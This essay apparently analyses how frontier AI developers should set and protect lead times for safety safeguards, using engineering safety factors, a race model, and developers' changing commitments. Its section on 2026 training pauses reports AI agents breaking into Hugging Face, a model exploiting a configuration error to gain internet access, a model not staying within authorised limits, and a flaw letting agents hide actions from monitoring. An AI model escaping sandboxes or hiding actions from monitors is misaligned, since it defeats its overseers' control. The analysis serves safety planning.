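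An outsider cannot easily tell whether a developer changed a standard to correct it or to make it easier to meet. Suppose 3 of the hypothetical developer's 12 months of build time are for protection against insiders. If it drops the requirement for that protection, its planned ready date moves from month 12 to month 9, and its lead time grows from 12 months to 15. Its calculated on-time probability rises from 91% to 95%, although the safeguard now stops fewer attackers. A developer should therefore commit to a standard when it calculates the lead time, and recalculate the original plan alongside any revised one.

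Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may lower its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, it must confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

The third condition could be hard to meet, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met. The fourth is easy to meet if the competitor has almost no safeguards. The clause also makes the meaning of "ready" depend partly on the least careful competitor's safeguards, which a developer cannot forecast from its own build records.

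### Anthropic's pause commitment

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. Under its original policy, the safety levels "implicitly" required it to stop training more powerful models if its safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. It argued that if it paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It also said that tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Its other reasons were a political climate opposed to regulation and security requirements that no company could meet alone.

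The promise had always included an escape clause, whose changes Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". The second let it do so if any competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They also point out that Anthropic kept all its existing protections in 2026. But protection against state hackers at RAND's fourth security level changed from a future requirement to a recommendation for the whole industry.

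Karnofsky's further reason is that the old policy would have required a slowdown if Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, and the slowdown could have badly damaged the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, though he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. A developer that gives in to such pressure records the crossing too late. Forecasts that predicted the crossing too late would then look less late than they were, and a correction for bias based on them would be too small.

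Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. If it has, or will soon have, a model that could automate the work of large research teams, and no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good. In April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause in other cases.

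Williams and Freund were at first critical of the change because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They came to view it more favourably, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause and preferred that it be honest about this rather than make a promise it would not keep. They still worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without publishing more about their risks in return.

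The commitment mattered for lead times because it made a late safeguard costly to the developer. Without it, the public bears more of the harm from a late safeguard, and the developer has less reason to start early. In the earlier example, a developer that counted only its own costs chose a lead time of 6 months instead of 14.7 months.

### Slack spent on other work

The Columbia disaster shows how a schedule can lose its margin without anyone deciding to remove it. The space shuttle broke up on 1 February 2003, killing seven astronauts, because foam from its fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported later that year that NASA headquarters had focused on launching a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004. NASA kept that target date even as earlier flights were delayed, which left less time for the remaining work.

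The Board found that the schedule had no margin left for unforeseen problems. Four flights in the last five months would have needed a processing effort comparable to the one just before the 1986 Challenger accident. The Board concluded that the schedule's importance may have begun to influence managers' decisions, including those about a foam strike in October 2002. During Columbia's last flight, managers worried about how the new strike might affect later launches.

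NASA had no commercial rival for this work, so schedule margin can run out even without competition when the end date is fixed and tasks run late. An AI developer faces the same risk if it announces a launch date and then cuts testing time to make up for every delay.

Slack can also disappear because people do too little work toward a distant target. Karnofsky saw this when Anthropic began to prepare for the safeguards beyond ASL-3. The work no longer had its earlier urgency, and the goals seemed daunting and abstract. The company could either attempt projects that would probably fail or improve security gradually and hope it would not need the full protection soon.

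Even when developers do work toward a target, they may neglect something more useful. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic may have neglected ordinary security improvements because it focused on protecting model weights and limiting outgoing data. A developer may be right to move staff off a target for this reason, but it should subtract the lost months from the lead time instead of assuming that the team will catch up.

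### A model of an AI race

Competition can lead developers to cut safety even when all of them would prefer a safe outcome. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman show this mathematically in *Racing to the precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins.

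The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e. The enmity e is 0 if the team does not care who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, its closest rival can let it win, which is worth (1 − e)s to the rival. Or the rival can cut its own safety to just below s − Δ and win, which is worth about s − Δ. The leader keeps its place only if the rival gains nothing by overtaking:

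s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s

The highest safety level the leader can choose without losing the race is therefore the lead divided by the enmity (Δ / e), capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the enmity falls to 0.4, the chance falls to 50%.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ / (ne), again up to a maximum of 1. The table gives the average chance of disaster when enmity is 1. A larger μ means teams differ more in ability, so cutting safety does less to help a team win.

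| Teams | Range of capability (μ) | Chance of disaster if teams know no capabilities | Chance of disaster if teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 23% |
| 5 | 4 | 20% | 45% |

More teams increase the danger. More information about capabilities does too, because a team with a small lead can then tell how much safety it has to give up to stay ahead.

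The percentages depend on the strong assumptions that there is only one race, the winner takes everything, and every bit of safety slows developers by the same amount. Real safeguards differ in how much they slow development. A misuse classifier barely slows research, and Anthropic found the cost of ASL-3 reasonable, while an isolated data centre could slow a company considerably. The model also leaves out regulators, customers and employees, who can penalise carelessness.

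The model helps to explain Anthropic's current policy. A company that delays only while it has a significant lead uses that lead for safety, as the leader in the model does. If its lead is three months, it can delay by about three months, however long the safeguard takes. Karnofsky doubts that the companies face a dilemma they could escape by cooperating, because he thinks some competitors would treat another company's pause as an opportunity.

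### Training pauses in 2026

Commercial pressure does not always keep AI companies from pausing valuable work, as OpenAI did several times in 2026. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 7 August the company paused internal work on GPT-6 Astra, whose hacking ability might have reached the Critical level, until that work met stricter security controls, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. By 18 August it had also paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run of this kind, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

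OpenAI tied the restart to a standard rather than a date. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes OpenAI vice president Amelia Glaese as saying that staff could not proceed for "as long as it takes to get there".

The company paused training again in September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed on 1 October. The Press Trust of India dated the incident to 20 September, so this pause lasted 11 days at most.

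Reuters reported in September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. Anthropic wrote in August that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

The shelved release best supports a planned margin of these cases, because OpenAI acted on a test before the public could use the model. The pauses after the Hugging Face attack and the September incident came once agents had got past their controls, so the lead time for the safeguards that should have contained those agents was negative.

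Pauses also look more effective than they are if nobody outside the company checks the repairs. In September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. In October, METR and the research group Redwood Research reported that a pilot review at OpenAI earlier in the year had found several new vulnerabilities in the company's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the ones affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

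### How much lead time a delay can replace

If a developer can reliably hold a model back for up to D months while it finishes a safeguard, the lead time it needs falls by the same amount:

lead time needed = 14.7 − D

With a credible three-month hold, the hypothetical developer needs a lead time of 11.7 months and can reach its 95% target by starting today. A two-week hold lowers the required lead time only to 14.2 months.

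The hold has to be credible. Starting today gives a 95% chance of being on time if managers are certain to accept a three-month delay, 93% if there is a 50% chance they will accept it, and 91% without a hold. The pauses of 2026 make holds of a few weeks believable for OpenAI and Anthropic. They provide little evidence for a hold of several months, and the invented developer, when late, would be about four months late on average.

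Delaying a release does not protect against theft or stop an AI agent from doing damage inside the company. Only a pause in training or internal use can help with those risks, and only if it begins before the dangerous model exists or acts.

It also does nothing about other developers' models. If three developers each have a forecast arrival date in month 24 and independent errors of 8 months, the median date on which the first of them crosses the threshold is about month 17, because only one has to be early. That first crossing is the date that matters for a safeguard such as DNA synthesis screening. In practice the developers' errors are correlated, so it would probably come somewhat later than month 17, but still before month 24.

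### Padding the plan

A planner who expects pressure to use up part of the lead time can ask for more at the start. If a quarter of it will be lost, a need for 14.7 months means planning

14.7 / 0.75 = 19.6 months

The quarter is an invented figure, and developers have published too few planned and actual lead times to replace it with a measured one. The calculation should leave out delays that the build record already includes, such as the staffing decision that held up Anthropic's study of isolated networks.

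Padding a lead time works only if people don't cut more time once they know about the padding. Managers who see 4.9 spare months in the plan may use them up and then cut the remaining time by the usual 25%.

| Lead time planned (months) | What is lost (invented) | Lead time left (months) | On-time probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14.7 | Nothing | 14.7 | 95% |
| 14.7 | A quarter | 11.0 | 89% |
| 19.6 | A quarter | 14.7 | 95% |
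| 19.6 | The padding, then a quarter of the rest | 11.0 | 89% |
| 19.6 | Nothing or half, equally likely | 19.6 or 9.8 | 92% |

If managers use up the extra lead time first, the developer is no better off than if it had never asked for it. Even if they don't, adding enough time to cover the average loss falls short of the target when the loss varies, because losing more time than average hurts more than losing less than average helps.

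NASA handled a similar problem by keeping part of a project's reserve at headquarters. A developer could require its board, or an officer who is not responsible for the launch, to approve any use of the padding and record what the developer gained from it. That would make the loss visible, but it would not help if the board faced the same competitive pressure as the managers.

The hypothetical developer cannot pad its lead time anyway, because a lead time of 19.6 months would have required it to start 7.6 months ago. If it starts today and loses a quarter of its 12 months, it has 9 months left and an 84% chance of being on time. It would do better to protect the time it has and secure the right to delay the model.

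### Published dates, release conditions and outside enforcement

A developer can protect its lead time by publishing a target date, refusing to release a model until the safeguard is ready, or accepting limits that someone else enforces.

| Method | If the model arrives early | Who judges readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published date | The date stays the same unless the developer changes it | Usually the developer | Missing it may cost only embarrassment |
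| Release condition | It applies once the developer finds that the model has crossed the threshold | Usually the developer | Pressure to find that the model is below the threshold or the safeguard is good enough |
| Outside enforcement | It can apply to every company at once | Auditors or a government | Assessors can be wrong or come under pressure |

Karnofsky thinks published goals can work without a threat to stop training. In his experience, much of the old policy's force came from everyone at Anthropic knowing that leadership supported a public goal, so anyone who endangered it met resistance. He finds targets work best when ambitious but achievable. By that standard, the hypothetical developer should publish the 12-month lead time it can still achieve and state how long it is prepared to hold the model back, rather than publish a plan that required work to start 2.7 months ago.

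A release condition is better suited to an uncertain arrival date because it applies whenever the model arrives, even if that is six months early. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* rules out deploying a model at the High level until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risks, and at the Critical level the requirement also covers development.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework leaves OpenAI to judge what "sufficiently" means. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that this is not much of a commitment without a stated level of assurance. Before it knows which model will need a safeguard, a developer could make its condition firmer by naming the test the safeguard has to pass.

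Of the three methods, only outside enforcement can also bind competitors. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes several rules for the United States. One would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for published safety research, which would leave little for building more capable models. Another would cap risk, for example at a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month, as judged by independent assessors with the same access as employees.

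The AI Futures Project considers the risk limit the best rule if regulators carry it out well, because it slows companies only when slowing down makes them safer. But it expects companies to press the assessors to find their models safe, and warns that a government could use the assessors' subjective judgements to punish a company it dislikes. Limits on computing power are cruder but easier to check.

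The group's proposal for AI used in AI research comes closest to a legal lead time. Companies could use a model for that work only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. This wait would give a company nine months to prepare its safeguard against sabotage by its own research agents. If auditors could reliably tell which work counts as AI research, the hypothetical developer would need a lead time of 5.7 months instead of 14.7, and its competitors would have to wait as well.

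## Where does the comparison with engineering fail?

The comparison fails mainly because AI developers have less evidence that their margins are adequate. Engineers trust a safety factor because many similar structures have survived with it, because they can load a copy until it breaks, and because strengthening a wing does not make gusts stronger. An AI developer faces each capability threshold only once, its own plans can change when it reaches that threshold, and attackers study its safeguards. The developer can still calculate lead times in the same way, but the resulting probabilities are less trustworthy. It therefore needs wider margins and a fallback that does not depend on the forecast.

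### One crossing per threshold

Zipay and colleagues explain that a single factor gives every copy of an aircraft the same verified strength, so a fleet's record shows whether the factor is adequate. A developer's record is much shorter. A developer with a 95% chance of having its safeguards ready in time for each threshold has a 77% chance of being on time for five in a row, but one with only a 75% chance each time still has a 24% chance.

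Engineers also estimate risks beyond what their records cover when failures are extremely rare. According to Koessler and colleagues, American aviation guidance limits failures that would prevent a safe landing to one per billion flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than 300 years to fly a billion hours.

A developer learns more if it scores its errors in months, and more still if it pools errors from different thresholds, though it has to allow for differences between the thresholds. Suppose the invented developer's six past forecasts all concerned hacking and the next concerns biology. If the average error varies between fields with a standard deviation of 6 months, the standard deviation of the arrival error rises from 8 months to √(8² + 6²), or 10 months, and the lead time for a 95% chance rises from 14.7 months to 17.7.

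### Loads that respond to the design

Some engineering loads respond to the design. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, notes that drivers with better brakes have driven faster or braked later. Similarly, a developer may scale up its next model sooner if a safeguard is ready. Investment can also bring the arrival date forward, and regulation can push it back.

Suppose the arrival date moves earlier by a fifth of any lead time the developer gains. If the hypothetical developer starts today, it then has 9.6 months instead of 12, and its probability of being ready on time falls from 91% to 86%. To end up with 14.7 months, it would have to plan for 18.4.

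Such reactions also distort the record of past errors. If a warning leads the developer to pause for three months and the model arrives three months late, a correct forecast looks three months off. The developer should log deliberate delays and subtract them from the arrival date before scoring the forecast.

When a load depends on behaviour, engineers limit the load by limiting the behaviour. Muller and Schmid observe that pilots have kept aircraft within their speed and manoeuvre limits without difficulty. A cap on training compute works in a similar way.

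### Attackers who adapt

Safety factors were not designed with attackers in mind. Hansson leaves open whether designers must protect a product against criminals and terrorists, and points out that bridge designers are traditionally held responsible if the bridge collapses but not for crimes committed in its dark corners.

The closest equivalent in structural engineering is a material that weakens with age. Raju and colleagues say the safety factor must allow for this weakening, and they recommend re-evaluating the factor periodically. Unlike corrosion, however, people who jailbreak models search for the weakest point.

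A lead time covers only the period until the safeguard first works. Suppose attackers find a serious flaw after 12 months on average and each repair takes two months. The safeguard then works 12/14, or 86%, of the time. If it has a 91% chance of being ready before the model crosses the threshold, it has about a 78% chance of being both ready and working when the model does so. A longer lead time could not raise this chance above 86%, but cutting repairs to half a month would raise it to 87% with the same lead time.

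### Testing a plan to failure

Muller and Schmid recount that Wilbur Wright told his father in 1900 that he was building his machine to carry about five times his weight and "testing every piece". A developer can similarly test a classifier by paying people to break it, but a lead time can be fully tested only when a model actually crosses the threshold. Before then, the developer can rehearse parts of the plan, for example by pretending that a model has crossed the threshold and timing how long staff take to restrict access.

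A structure can also survive an overload, which lets engineers find the mistake. On the Space Shuttle's first flight, the pressure wave from booster ignition buckled a strut. The crew returned safely, and NASA replaced the strut and used water to dampen the wave on later flights. An AI developer may get similar warnings from failed jailbreaks, but if someone steals a dangerous model, the developer cannot correct the mistake before the next theft.

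### Old errors in a faster period

Engineers can use old strength tests because new metal is made by much the same process as the metal that was tested. Even so, the metal in a scrapped ring of the kind that joined the Shuttle's boosters to its fuel tank tested weaker than the design required. AI progress is much less stable, so past forecast errors may be a poor guide to future ones.

Toxicologists have a method for evidence that does not quite fit the case. As Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, describe it, they start from the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals and divide it by several factors:

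reference dose = animal dose / (U_A × U_H × U_S × U_D × M)

U_A allows for differences between animals and people, and U_H for unusually sensitive people. Both are commonly 10. U_S allows for studies that were too short, U_D for missing data, and M for anything else that experts consider important. If U_A and U_H are both 10, an animal dose of 100 milligrams becomes 1 milligram for people, or 0.1 milligrams if another factor of 10 is needed for missing data.

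A developer can likewise assume a larger error when its evidence fits poorly. If a new cause of error has replaced the one behind its six past misses, the invented developer's residual error on the arrival date is about 13 months instead of 8, or 1.6 times as large. The lead time for a 95% chance of being on time rises to 22.4 months, and starting today gives an 81% chance. Clausen and Cantwell add that learning more does not always justify a smaller factor, because people may turn out to be more sensitive than rats.

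The developer should also revise its margin as evidence arrives. Suppose in six months a second, independent forecast puts the threshold in month 18, with the same error of 8 months. Averaging the two gives month 21, with an error of 8/√2, or 5.7 months. A safeguard due in month 12 then has three months less lead time, but its on-time probability is still 90% because the threshold date is more certain. If both forecasts extrapolate the same trend, the error stays near 8 months and the probability falls to 84%.

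### A factor with the force of law

The law requires airliner manufacturers to use a safety factor of 1.5, while AI developers mostly set their own margins through voluntary commitments. A legal minimum would prevent the least careful developer from choosing no margin, but someone would first have to justify the number.

Developers can still copy the way engineers control exceptions. Raju and colleagues found that NASA projects had rewritten the agency's standard into their own requirements, and that some had lowered the safety factor by relaxing a requirement. They recommend that each reduction have a documented waiver and that no waiver for reusable hardware set a precedent. A developer could apply the same rules whenever it shortens a lead time.

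### Risk, uncertainty and the limits of calculation

Hansson distinguishes risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they do not. He lists five sources of failure that safety factors usually cover. The table pairs each with an equivalent for lead times.

| Source of failure | Equivalent for a lead time | Covered by the lead-time formula? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher loads than expected | The model arrives early | Yes |
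| Weaker materials than expected | The build overruns | Yes |
| Imperfect theory of how the structure fails | The threshold measures the wrong ability | No |
| Unknown ways to fail | Attackers use a method nobody foresaw | No |
| Human error | Staff overlook the crossing | No |

Even the first two are hard to quantify at the extremes. Engineers often have too few data to tell one plausible distribution from another, such as a gamma from a lognormal. For the hypothetical build, with a mean of 12 months and an error of 4, these two distributions have similar 95th percentiles, 19.2 and 19.4 months, but their 99.9th percentiles are almost three months apart, at 28.2 and 31.0. Elishakoff discusses safety factors that do not depend on the exact shape, but such guarantees require longer lead times. Cantelli's inequality required 39 months for a 95% chance.

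The last three sources involve mistakes in the theory or its use. Hansson doubts that a calculation can correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong. Suppose a developer calculates a 0.1% chance of being late, but there is a 5% chance that its model of the problem is wrong, in which case it will be late 30% of the time. The overall chance of being late is then

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 30% = 1.6%

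Almost all of that comes from the possible mistake, so refining the 0.1% would achieve very little.

Hansson illustrates the point with an imaginary ship that analysts have calculated to be almost unsinkable. Lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved, but he would still install them because the calculation may be wrong. The equivalent for an AI developer is to keep a fallback ready, such as restricting a model to vetted users, even when the planned safeguard is very likely to be on time.

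*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) sorts 24 principles into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. It argues that the distinction between risk and uncertainty helps explain important aspects of these principles. *Safety and decision-making* goes further and argues that safety has to include reducing uncertainty as well as risk. A lead time is only a safety reserve, so on this view a developer also needs measures from the other groups.

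Supporters of probabilistic design reply that a Bayesian analysis, in which engineers can assign probabilities to their own ignorance, should in principle cover every uncertainty (Vrouwenvelder, 2014, *Reliability based structural design*). But Vrouwenvelder acknowledges that engineers in practice still use other methods, such as designing for robustness.

Muller and Schmid warn that a calculated reliability can create unjustified confidence. They also describe a study in which simplified analysis required up to 70% more steel than rigorous analysis, which gave the structures extra strength that nobody had planned. A developer that replaces its engineers' cautious habits with an exact formula could similarly lose a safety margin it didn't know it had.

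Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, conclude that the two methods complement each other. Probabilistic analysis is particularly useful for setting priorities and judging the effect of safety measures, but in most applications it cannot give an objective probability of failure. Safety factors are still needed for dangers that cannot be assigned a meaningful probability.

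These views lead to different lead times:

- A purely probabilistic planner would use the calculated quantile, 14.7 months.
- A planner who relied on convention might accept the 6 months that come from multiplying the build time by 1.5.
- A planner who used both might add a fifth to the calculated figure to allow for mistakes, for a total of 17.6 months.

Convention alone is the weakest way to set a lead time. Clausen and Cantwell give the example of staying three seconds behind the car in front, a margin that comes from long experience with drivers and brakes. AI developers have no comparable experience. Combining the methods is more defensible, although the extra fifth is as arbitrary as the aircraft safety factor once was. The added time also helps only with mistakes that lose time. A filter designed for the wrong ability will fail no matter how early it is ready, so the fallback matters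 more than the additional months.

### Monitoring in exchange for margin

A developer that uses monitoring can justify a smaller margin if it can act on what it learns. When NASA's programmes accepted the factor of 1.4, they controlled the loads more closely and added instruments that let engineers check their structural models against flight data. Zipay and colleagues say this was meant to make overloads less likely, in proportion to the lower factor. In their simple bell-curve model, lowering the factor from 1.5 to 1.4 leaves the chance of failure unchanged if the scatter of the loads falls by about 7%.

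The hypothetical developer would need a larger improvement, because reaching 95% with a start today requires cutting its arrival error by about a quarter.

Measurements also go out of date. On the Shuttle's third flight, the wind changed between the last balloon measurement and the launch and slightly overloaded one spot on the wing. If AI capability doubles every four months, a model can be 1.7 times as capable as a test suggested three months earlier.

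Even an accurate warning is useful only if the developer can hold the model back. Suppose tests in month 8 show that the model will cross the threshold in month 10, while the safeguard is due in month 12. Unless the developer holds the model back for two months, it will be past the threshold without the safeguard for those two months, despite the warning.

Physical limits justify a smaller margin better than observation does. Muller and Schmid suggest that a lower safety factor may make sense for parts such as flight controls, because their power systems limit the load. A hard limit on a training run offers similar protection if managers cannot easily lift it.

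Whether something can be repaired also matters. Engineers used slightly stricter rules for the thickness of parts on the International Space Station than on the Orion spacecraft, partly because nobody could inspect or repair the station's structure for more than 15 years. A developer can repair a filter on its own servers but cannot recall a stolen model, so it should be much more reluctant to accept a smaller safety margin in exchange for monitoring when the danger is theft.

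### Safeguards nobody knows how to build

A safety factor cannot fix a poor design, and extra lead time likewise helps only if research can produce a working safeguard within it.

Suppose the invented developer must find a method before its 12-month build can begin. If a workable method exists, the search takes 12 months on average, and each month of searching has the same chance of success. The errors in the arrival date and build are unchanged in the table.

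| Research starts | On time if a method certainly exists | On time if there is a 60% chance that one exists |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 56% | 33% |
| 12 months ago | 82% | 49% |
| 24 months ago | 93% | 56% |
| 48 months ago | 99% | 59% |

The first extra year helps a lot in both cases. After that, the main limit is the chance that no method exists, which keeps the last column at or below 60% however long the head start.

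Anthropic went from having no reliable defence against universal jailbreaks to working classifiers in less than two years, but RAND's highest security level was still out of reach in 2024. Some safeguard research may also require experiments on a model close to the threshold, which would make the years before such a model exists less useful than they appear in the table.

A developer facing this kind of uncertainty should plan for the possibility that the research fails. Hansson's first principle of safe design is to remove a hazard instead of containing it, which for AI could mean keeping dangerous material out of the training data or not training the model at all. Koessler and colleagues say that stating how much risk is acceptable can also keep a company from locking in safety measures too early. The developer could then switch to whichever method works, and leave the model untrained if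 none does.
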